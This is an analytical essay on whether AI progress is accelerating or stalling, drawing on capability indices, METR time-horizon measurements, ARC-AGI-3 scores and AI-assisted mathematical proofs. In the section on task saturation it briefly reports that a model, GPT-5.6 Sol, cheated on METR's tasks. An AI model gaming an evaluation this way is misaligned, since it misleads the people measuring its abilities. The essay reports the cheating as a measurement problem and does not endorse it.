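That spring, Benjamin Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, the AECI. It was on trend by outside estimates of its score on Epoch's public index, the ECI. His best guess was that the AECI contained more programming and agent tasks, while the top of the ECI depended more on mathematics.

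A reader commented on the post that the outside estimate used Anthropic's own figures, converted to the public scale. If so, both results come from the same tests, and different benchmarks cannot explain the disagreement. A simpler explanation is that the two results compare Mythos Preview with different trends. Anthropic drew its trend through its own earlier models, and the public scores show that its Opus models had been two to five months behind the industry trend. A model five months ahead of Anthropic's trend could therefore be close to the industry's.

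The conversion put Mythos Preview at about 161, while Epoch's later trend line gives 159.5 for that date. Todd had also heard that 161 was slightly too high, because Anthropic had assigned the score of 130 to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Epoch's September data, the original version scores 130 and the October 2024 update scores 134.3. The first official score for a released model of this class was Fable 5's 162.5 in June, half a point above the trend line. That fits Anthropic catching up better than it fits the whole field speeding up.

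In July, thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 5* that the AECI supported Anthropic's judgement that the cheaper Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos. The public scores are consistent with this, with Opus 5 less than a point below Fable 5. If Mythos Preview had been a measurement fluke, or a one-off that Anthropic could not reproduce cheaply, Opus 5 should have scored closer to the old Opus trend.

### What two releases in April were worth

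At the end of March 2026, someone could have asked two questions. Will Anthropic's next frontier model be at least 5 points above the company's old AECI line? If so, will the next Opus be within 2 points of that line? The probabilities below are invented to show the method, and readers can substitute their own.

| | Fizzle view | Steady-growth view | Speeding-up view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview at least 5 points above | 3% | 10% | 25% |
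| Opus 4.7 within 2 points, given that jump | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Both | 2.1% | 7% | 12.5% |

On these numbers, the two releases are 3.3 times as likely under steady growth as under a fizzle, and 1.8 times as likely under speeding up as under steady growth. Someone who began with equal confidence in all three views would end up about 10% confident in a fizzle, 32% in steady growth and 58% in speeding up.

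In this example, Opus 4.7 is only slight evidence against AI progress speeding up, because an ordinary result from it was likely under every view. If AI is making research faster, the benefits should eventually reach every new model. But Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement, so how long Mythos could have helped with its development depends on how long Anthropic had already been using Mythos internally. Opus was also the cheaper line.

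The 1.8 depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Opus, and Todd took this as a sign that it was about five times larger. If Anthropic had spent an unusual amount on training, the gains would have come earlier than on a normal schedule. Someone who knew in March that a much larger model was coming might have put the chance of the jump at 25% if growth was steady and 35% if it was speeding up. The combined probabilities would then both be 17.5%, and the releases would not favour either hypothesis.

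A jump is also weaker evidence of speeding up if the model was picked after its score was known. If each of ten releases has a 10% chance of being an outlier under steady growth, the chance of at least one outlier is 65%. If progress is speeding up and each release has a 25% chance, it is 94%. Finding that at least one of the last ten models was far above trend therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4, compared with 2.5 for a jump in a model named beforehand. Mythos Preview became famous because it stood out, and many people who cite it had no prediction on record.

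### Which future scores would separate the views

Todd suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. This was a sensible test because a single above-trend release could reflect either a one-off gain or faster progress. The table starts with a model 5.8 points above a trend line that rises 13.6 points a year, and shows how far later frontier models would be from that line.

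| What happens next | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Gains stop | 1.0 below | 7.8 below |
| The old rate returns after a one-off jump | 5.8 above | 5.8 above |
| The rate doubles once | 12.6 above | 19.4 above |
| The rate doubles, then doubles again after 6 months | 12.6 above | 33.0 above |

Six months of scores could show whether progress had jumped once or doubled its rate, but not whether the rate would double again. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress, including unreleased models, had become 1.9 times as steep. This is close to the third row, but it could also fit the fourth.

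The public ECI gives a rough indication of whether the field as a whole stayed on trend over the past year. Each frontier score could be wrong by three points or more, so this estimate uses a 90% range of 5 points either way for the difference between two scores. The observed gain of 16 points is then about 75 times as likely if the true rate was 14 points a year as if it was 7, which is strong evidence that the rate had not halved by November 2026. The evidence against a speedup is much weaker, because the same gain is only 1.7 times as likely at 14 points a year as at 21. Progress could have become 50% faster without this being clear from the index.

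With errors of that size, two rates are easy to tell apart once their predictions differ by about 10 points. If the rate doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, that would take between eight and nine months. If it rose to 21 or fell to 7, it would take 17 months. Using every release instead of just the first and last would shorten the wait somewhat, but not by much if all the frontier scores depend on the same few hard tests.

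If growth stays steady, the best score in late November 2027 will be about 187 on the November scale. A score below 180 would favour the fizzle view, unless there had been a deliberate slowdown or a shortage of usable tests. A score above 194 would favour a faster rate, and would most strongly support the speeding-up view if clearly more of the year's gain came in the second half than in the first. For all three comparisons, Epoch must recalculate the 2026 scores alongside the new ones, because re-estimation could otherwise shift scores by a few points and be mistaken for two or three months of progress.

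## Whether models complete ever longer tasks

The Epoch index has no natural unit, so a bend in its curve may come from how the scale was built. METR's time horizon is measured in hours of skilled human work, which makes a slowdown easier to interpret. If the horizon keeps doubling, models will soon finish projects that take people weeks. If it stalls at a day or two, people will still have to break most longer projects into pieces and check each one.

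METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. METR also found that the time an expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will complete it. The measure depends on this finding, because otherwise tasks that take people longer would not be harder for models.

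### How success rates become a time horizon

No existing benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for the models of 2025. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The first has 66 small software tasks that take a person one to 30 seconds. The second, RE-Bench, has machine-learning research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The third, HCAST, covers programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning.

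Once METR has human times and a model's results for every task, it compares the model's success with the logarithm of task length. Take an invented model with these results:

| Time a person needs | Model's success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 16 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 16 hours | 20% | 1 to 4 |

Whenever the task gets four times longer, the odds of success fall by a factor of four. If we take logarithms of both, the points lie on a straight line:

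ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t),

This is METR's logistic curve in another form, where p is the probability of success, t is the human time and h is the 50% horizon. Here h is four hours and the slope, β, is 1. Real results never fit the curve exactly, so a computer searches for the values of h and β that fit them best.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are 4 to 1, which is one hour for this model. In general it equals h / 4^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. This is a quarter of h when β = 1 and about a tenth when β = 0.6.

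If a successor released eight months later has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the horizon has doubled twice, so the doubling time is four months. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, steady doubling looks like a straight line. The line flattens if progress fizzles and steepens if it speeds up.

A horizon of four hours means that the model is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person four hours, though the model might finish them in ten minutes. The result applies only to tasks like METR's, so it does not mean that the model could do half of everything a person does in an afternoon.

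### From minutes to a working day

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete tasks that took a programmer about 30 seconds. The table shows the length of tasks that later models could complete by early 2026. The first five rows use METR's January estimates, which are based on an enlarged set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. METR later corrected an error in the model it used to make these estimates, so the January figures for recent AI models may be slightly high.

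| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Width of interval, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.1 |
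| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.6 |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon doubled 7.7 times in 35 months, or about once every four and a half months. Faster, Please! reports in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that Claude Mythos Preview then reached roughly 16 hours, the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

The measured speed of the trend depends on the starting date and the set of tasks. METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With the older set of tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024, even though most of the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Using them lowered its estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which made the trend steeper.

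At the same time, METR switched its testing software to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To check whether this mattered, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software, but the effect on the time horizons was small compared with the uncertainty in those estimates. When METR ran three models on the new tasks with both programs, the horizons were almost identical. The switch therefore explains little of the faster trend.

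*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about the January figures, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow again in 2026 or 2027. By then, reinforcement learning would use a large share of computing budgets, so companies could no longer increase spending on it much faster than their total spending. This is one of the more useful predictions of a slowdown because it gives a cause and a date.

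### Why the older tasks ran out

Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, which left few that could set an upper limit on its ability. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

The January update was meant to help with this. METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. (Cotra's lower count of 19 covers only tasks longer than eight hours, so it may leave out those METR put at exactly eight.) For Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and had to estimate how long the rest take.

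METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. By June, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mainly on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. Before Opus 5.5's September release, METR (2026) evaluated the model on five difficult tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a language model quickly. A few hard tasks can show whether a model is useful for AI research, but they cannot replace a long series of comparable measurements.

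### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR updated its chart on 20 November with tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures come from The Information, as relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, so they are less certain than METR's January estimates, which have published intervals.

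They fit the earlier series well. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February and the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra. That is slightly more than a working week of about 40 hours. The agreement matters because METR had run out of hard enough tasks in between. If progress had stopped at the level of Opus 4.6 and the shortage of hard tasks had hidden this, the longer tasks should have revealed it.

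The older, slower trend predicted this much less accurately. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calculated that the 2019–2025 trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The horizon had already reached about twice that by September. If it kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would pass a working month, about 167 hours, in spring 2027. In 2025, METR expected AI to be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

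However, the new doubling time of 3.6 months is poor evidence that growth has recently sped up or slowed down. It is shorter than the four months that METR's earlier chart is often said to show and longer than January's figure of 89 days, or 2.9 months. But the estimates use different tasks and may start from different dates. A doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten in a year, the same rate as in the LessWrong post's title, so the slowdown the post predicted had not clearly begun.

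Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) announced the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". One reason is that few companies could afford to have several experts spend weeks on each of dozens of test tasks, so the human completion times for long tasks depend more on estimates. If METR's estimates for week-long tasks were double the true times, Astra's horizon would be about 20 hours instead of 40. That would set the trend back by one doubling, or 3.6 months, but would not show that the trend had ended.

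Newsroom America reports that models remained weaker on the update's judgement tasks than on coding, so the finding that growth continues applies mainly to work that a computer can grade. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some evidence from outside METR's test set. It estimates that the success rate of OpenAI's agents on real research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

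### A rival curve with a ceiling

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data could just as well show growth that was about to level off. They reanalysed 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had fitted a logistic curve to the horizons and concluded that its midpoint, after which growth slows, lay far in the future. The logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted had its midpoint on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published.

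The way Ge and colleagues fitted their curve explains much of the difference. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so an estimate that is double the true value counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so predicting ten minutes for a model with a five-minute horizon adds 25 to the total error, while predicting 200 minutes for a model with a 170-minute horizon adds 900. Their curve therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and because it has to bend somewhere, it bends where those models lie.

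Ge and colleagues' logistic curve had a typical error of about five minutes, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential, if the horizons are in minutes as in METR's data. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because METR did not choose its curve to minimise that kind of error. They also tested their curves on the same models they had used to fit them. They present a plateau as a plausible alternative and do not claim to have refuted METR.

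Their more interesting model separates two sources of ability:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r),

where h is the time horizon, b is the ability of the base model, r is the ability added by training it to reason, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For models without reasoning training, r is zero. Both b and r follow logistic curves over time. The two abilities multiply because reasoning is of little use without a good base model and makes a good one much more useful.

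The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Rapid progress in reasoning can therefore hide a stall in base models until reasoning slows too. Ge and colleagues put the midpoint for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's old exponential until early July 2026 and then levels off.

The simple logistic curve already no longer fits the data. A logistic curve can rise to at most twice its midpoint value. On the older tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July, so the midpoint must be near 100 minutes and the ceiling near 200. In METR's comparison, the newer tasks lengthen recent models' horizons by up to 55%, which would raise the ceiling to about 5.2 hours. Opus 4.6 exceeded that ceiling, with a horizon of about 12 hours and a wide interval that starts at 5.3 hours.

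The model with two sources of ability is harder to test. METR's old trend, starting from GPT-5.1 Codex Max, gives a horizon of about six hours for July 2026. If base models had nearly stopped improving by then, reasoning could roughly double that, to about 13 hours. Adjusting for the newer tasks gives at most 20 hours. A 40-hour working week is twice that, and Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had exceeded the two-source model's predictions even before the expected plateau. But one extra doubling is within the error of some of METR's estimates, and by November only a few months of releases had tested the predicted slowdown.

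Ge and colleagues also allow that the horizon may grow linearly, gaining the same number of hours each year. It grew from 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, or about 24 minutes a month. At that pace it would have reached nine hours by September 2026, less than a quarter of a working week.

A supporter could reply that something new, such as better harnesses or agents that work in teams, added a third source of ability in 2026. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that a breakthrough would restart growth. But if we may add a new source whenever the data exceed the forecast, the model no longer predicts a plateau. It becomes a reasonable description of how progress works, but METR's chart cannot show whether developers will keep finding new sources.

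### Objections to the measure

Nathan Witkin argues more broadly that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace many workers, in part because the tasks are unrealistic (Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*). He cites METR's own list of how the tasks differ from ordinary work. A computer can grade every task, models do not have to deal with other people or agents, and few tasks require efficient use of a limited resource or have severe consequences for mistakes. In a real job, a programmer might permanently delete a customer's records.

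This objection is right about models' level of ability but less damaging to the trend. A 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks does not show that a model can do a week of someone's job, and Naam found far shorter horizons in real research at OpenAI and Google. If real work were always eight times harder, the same model could handle only five-hour jobs. But with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach 40-hour jobs in less than 11 months. The objection would apply to the trend too if the gap between METR's tasks and real work were growing, for example because companies trained mostly on tasks that a computer can grade.

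Witkin also criticises the human times, which come from what he calls a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. Naam mentions an estimate that a specialist in the relevant field may be up to ten times as fast as a generally skilled programmer. Using specialists' times throughout would set the chart back about a year at the recent rate of growth.

The slope changes only if the error grows or shrinks with task length. If real times rise in proportion to METR's times raised to the power 0.8, a doubling time of 3.6 months is really 4.5 months. For the real doubling time to be a year, the power would have to be 0.3, which means that tasks METR considers ten times as long would really take only twice as long. An error that large seems unlikely for tasks with measured times, but it is harder to rule out for week-long tasks whose times are estimates. Timing a few people on a random sample of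 those tasks would help settle this.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but thinks it is a mistake to measure their difficulty for a machine by how long they take humans. One task, writing a program that matches payments across time zones and currencies, takes experts nearly 24 hours. Much of that time might go into typing and checking details, which a computer does quickly. A model may also fail at something a child could do in seconds, such as circling the letter r in "strawberry".

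METR replies that, in its data, the time a task takes humans predicts well whether a model will succeed. This supports using the scale for similar tasks. It does not show that an hour of programming and an hour of negotiation are equally hard for a model, so the chart is not a sound basis for predicting when AI will be able to do both. Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. If so, METR's chart can still show that models complete longer tasks, but not that "true" capability is growing exponentially.

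Marcus also criticises the 50% threshold. A programmer who failed half of all assignments would not keep a job for long. The 80% horizon partly answers this criticism. On the older tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for earlier models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Someone who looked only at the 80% figures in November 2025 could have concluded that progress had stalled.

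In the long run, however, reliability clearly did not lag behind. According to Naam, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours, nine times that of Opus 4.5 less than five months earlier. The 50% horizon roughly tripled over the same period. Some of the difference may come from the change of tasks.

Even an 80% success rate is too low for many jobs. If METR's curve held at the extremes, Mythos Preview would complete tasks of about ten minutes (16 hours divided by 99) 99% of the time. For Opus 4.5, the length would be about seven seconds. METR's data cannot confirm these figures, because one flawed task in a hundred would be enough to distort them. But they show how a model can rightly be called capable of two days' work and still be too unreliable to work unsupervised for an hour. A model that fails half the time can still save a lot of work where results are easy to check, as in much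 of programming.

### What a real slowdown would look like

The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 and shows where different kinds of growth would lead a year later.

| Growth after September 2026 | Horizon in September 2027 |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 3.6 months, as before | About 400 hours |
| Doubles half as often | About 127 hours |
| Gains as many hours as in the previous year | About 76 hours |
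| Stops | 40 hours |

Only the last row shows progress stopping completely, but the row above it would also support the fizzle view. If models gained 36 hours a year, they would still set records and get good headlines. But their progress would flatten quickly on a logarithmic chart, because the first 36 hours would be nearly a doubling and the next 36 only about half a doubling.

If measurements stay as noisy as they were for Opus 4.6, it could be hard to tell whether growth has continued or halved. After a year, the first two rows, which represent those two cases, differ by 1.7 doublings. With two independent estimates as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.6, a result exactly on the first row would be only about twice as likely if growth had continued as if it had halved. With intervals as narrow as those for Opus 4.5, it would be about 11 times as likely. Writing enough long tasks and timing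 people on them could therefore do more to settle the argument than another year of releases.

A flat line can also come from the way METR scores cheating, as it did with Sol, or from a shortage of hard tasks. Anyone who sees a bend therefore has reason to check whether the newest models still fail many of the longest tasks and whether the 80% horizon has flattened too. The 80% horizon is particularly useful because it falls among shorter tasks, for which METR has measured more human completion times.

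One disappointing model from one company would not be enough to show that progress is fizzling, since the next release might make up the shortfall, as Mythos Preview did after Opus 4.5's weak 80% result. If the best models from several companies fell two doublings behind the old trend line, with spending still rising and no deliberate pause, that would be the best evidence so far from checkable work that AI progress will fizzle. At the recent pace, falling that far behind would take a little over seven months with no growth, or more than a year with growth at half the old rate.

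## Whether models solve problems unlike those they were trained on

METR's tasks come mostly from fields in which models get a lot of training, so a model might finish a week of such work and still fail a ten-minute puzzle unlike any it was trained on. If models can only recombine what they have seen, progress should stall wherever examples run out, as people who expect a fizzle predict, but a shortage of examples need not stop models that can solve new kinds of problems.

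"Recombine" can mean adapting a stored solution to a slightly different problem, or joining methods from distant fields in a way nobody has tried. A model that could only adapt stored solutions should stall early. Joining methods from distant fields leads much further, and a good deal of human research consists of doing so.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how well AI handles unfamiliar problems. Each task is a small turn-based game without instructions. The player has to discover by trial and error what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. Players also score higher if they use fewer actions. People can solve every game, but the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

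That launch was good evidence for the fizzle view. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's original set of grid puzzles, but it scored only 0.37% on the new games, according to an early version of the paper. If it had solved the puzzles through a general skill at working out unfamiliar rules, it should have scored higher on the games.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, the Opus line gained 6.6 points on the Epoch index, about the industry's usual rate. So the leap on ARC-AGI-3 does not mean that progress in general had sped up. Either ordinary progress took the models past some threshold, or developers had trained them on similar games. The foundation kept its test games hidden, but by September the format had been public for six months. The fairest measure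 of how a model handles novelty is its score on the day a new format appears, so the first scores on the next format will be more informative than any further gain on ARC-AGI-3.

ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which runs every company's model the same way, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. Context management determines which earlier moves and discoveries stay in the text the model works from as a game goes on. Both runs used the same model, so a difference in the model cannot explain the 37-point gap.

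The gap suggests that Astra could usually work out the rules but often failed on the Standard harness because it lost track of what it had learned. This assumes that OpenAI's features help with memory in general and contain no hints about games of this kind. If that is right, the model solved the games, and the features only helped it keep track of what it had learned. But Astra's 99.9% is not comparable with Opus 5's 30.16%, because Opus 5 ran without those features. Running Opus 5 with equally good context management would show how much of Astra's lead comes from the model.

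The higher score is the relevant one for judging whether an AI system can master an unfamiliar game, since customers use the model and its software together. It also weakens the argument that language models cannot learn on the job, because the system learned by acting and used what it had learned, at least within a single game. ARC Prize nevertheless said it was not claiming that Astra had reached general intelligence.

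### From test questions to open problems

Mathematicians wrote the problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath, to resemble research, but each has a definite answer that a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch had meanwhile corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. These changes explain little of the gain. Even if 42% of the original tier had been impossible to solve, the best model of 2025 would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

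Unlike the answer to a test question, which somebody already knows, the solution to an open problem could not have been in the training text. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* traces the current run of results to 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. This was the first time a language model had settled a fairly well-known problem.

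In August, Anthropic announced a result about the Riemann zeta function. For suitable numbers s, the function is the endless sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

and mathematicians extend it to almost all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that every zero of the function, apart from some well-understood ones, has real part 1/2. This would tightly constrain how prime numbers are distributed. An Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the hypothesis. It failed, but according to Anthropic it raised the proven share of zeros on that line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

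Gusev and Bernal Neira report that Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about 60 subagents. Mathematicians then read and condensed the argument, and Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof, accepted a formal version. Someone later reached the same bounds by another method, so there is little reason to doubt the result. But Scientific American judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would not settle it, because among infinitely many zeros, exceptions can make up 0% of the total.

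On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, meaning that some quantity in the flow becomes infinite in a finite time, even when the force driving the fluid is smooth. About 10,000 agents found the argument in 88 hours, and formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for solving this problem, said the problem had "apparently been settled". But when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote later that month, independent mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page report or checking whether the statement verified in Lean was the one OpenAI claimed.

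Humans may have taken the most original step. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's agents relied heavily on a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which departed radically from the methods most mathematicians were using. The agents therefore did not have to find the promising direction themselves. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, also relied on this strategy and had used AI to prove closely related results. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after hearing of their progress, while OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his prompts to its models.

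OpenAI released hundreds more results on 6 October. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* counts 377 and Understanding AI 706. Almost all came from a simple prompt, with nobody steering the model through the mathematics. They included two proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the full one. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the formal proofs OpenAI provided and confirming that they were internally consistent, although he did not understand any of them. This is a useful check on the logic, but not on whether the results are new or important. The number of results is also weak evidence of the success rate without the number of problems attempted. A test on a list of open problems fixed in advance, with a set budget for each problem and all failures reported, would provide much stronger evidence.

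### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The note came with 17 million lines of Lean code but no written proof, because the readable version Claude produced ran to more than 250,000 pages. The code also covered a generalised hypothesis about a larger family of functions.

The next day *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof. Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the raw proof, and two of them have been formally proved unable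 to accept a false proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found no assumptions in the main theorems beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

Lean's checker applies logical rules literally, one by one, and is not a language model, so using it to check an AI model's proof is not circular. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts this logic with the statistical methods of AI models. The proof could be wrong only if several independent programs missed the same error or experts misread the statement being proved. Both are very unlikely, so it is reasonable to treat the hypothesis as proved.

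Nobody understood the whole proof when Lean accepted it. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his account of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Before considering a prize, it requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years. Within days, the code had shrunk to about 76,000 lines, which should help people understand it. thezvi credits Anthropic and Claude with shortening it, while Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, credits a team of mathematicians.

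Alpöge contributed much more than the employee who had asked for an attempt in August. He has a doctorate in mathematics from Princeton and had dreamed of solving this problem since he was a student. In 1969, Sergei Stepanov had found a new proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, using a trick from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a possible substitute for the trick, a long chain of transformations known as theta lifts, and steered Claude towards it. Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be and, by his account, "far outpaced" him near the end. The result is therefore stronger evidence of what an expert and a model can do together than of what Claude can do alone.

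The proof is still unusually strong evidence, because people had named this problem in advance as a test. With other famous problems, one could suspect that AI had solved only the ones that happened to suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime campaigner on AI risk, made this point in comments quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. A week before the proof, forecasters had expected one around 2035. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had said in October that a proof needed something beyond current AI and might come by 2050.

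According to Understanding AI, superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another of the Clay Institute's seven prize problems would be solved by the end of the year. Suppose a forecaster who agreed with them also saw a 50% chance that models stall in mathematics once examples run out. The 10% might then have been the average of 1% if models do stall and 19% if they don't. The proof would cut that forecaster's confidence in a stall from 50% to 5%. Someone who expects a stall only where nobody can check results quickly had no reason to think the proof less likely than others did, so they need not change their mind.

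### Other proofs announced in November and December

Along with the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed to have shown that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down even with no outside force, which is closer to what most people mean by the problem. The Lean communities' certificate of 21 November does not cover this claim.

On 23 November Anthropic posted a 70-page paper, with Claude as its sole author, containing a claimed proof of Valiant's conjecture, a 1979 problem about how many additions and multiplications certain calculations require. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. Lean and a second checker accepted the formal proof, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's warning that no human mathematician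 had checked it. If experts confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, the result would be better evidence than the Riemann proof for judging what a model can find without an expert to guide it.

Google's main result concerns a 1957 conjecture by Hugo Hadwiger that eight smaller copies of any solid without dents or holes are enough to cover it. By 2023 mathematicians had proved this for 14 copies. A system built on Gemini 4 Carbon proved it for eight, according to Infobae's *Gemini 4 Carbon de Google resolvió un problema matemático de 70 años* (2026). *Hadwiger's Covering Conjecture in Three Dimensions* (2026), by Dror Eger, Sariel Har-Peled and Goran Žužić, presents the proof. Human experts simplified and reviewed it, and the proof checker Lean verified it. The conjecture remains open in higher dimensions.

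The weakest of these claims is Google DeepMind's announcement in December that its agents had proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) notes that the company had not released its Lean code, so outsiders could not repeat the check.

### Search or new ideas

A skeptic can accept all these proofs and still expect AI progress to fizzle elsewhere. Because a computer can check proofs, a company can run thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. Understanding AI suggests that models may solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky is far more worried about where the methods will lead, but he too expects them to generalise to things "you can definitely test".

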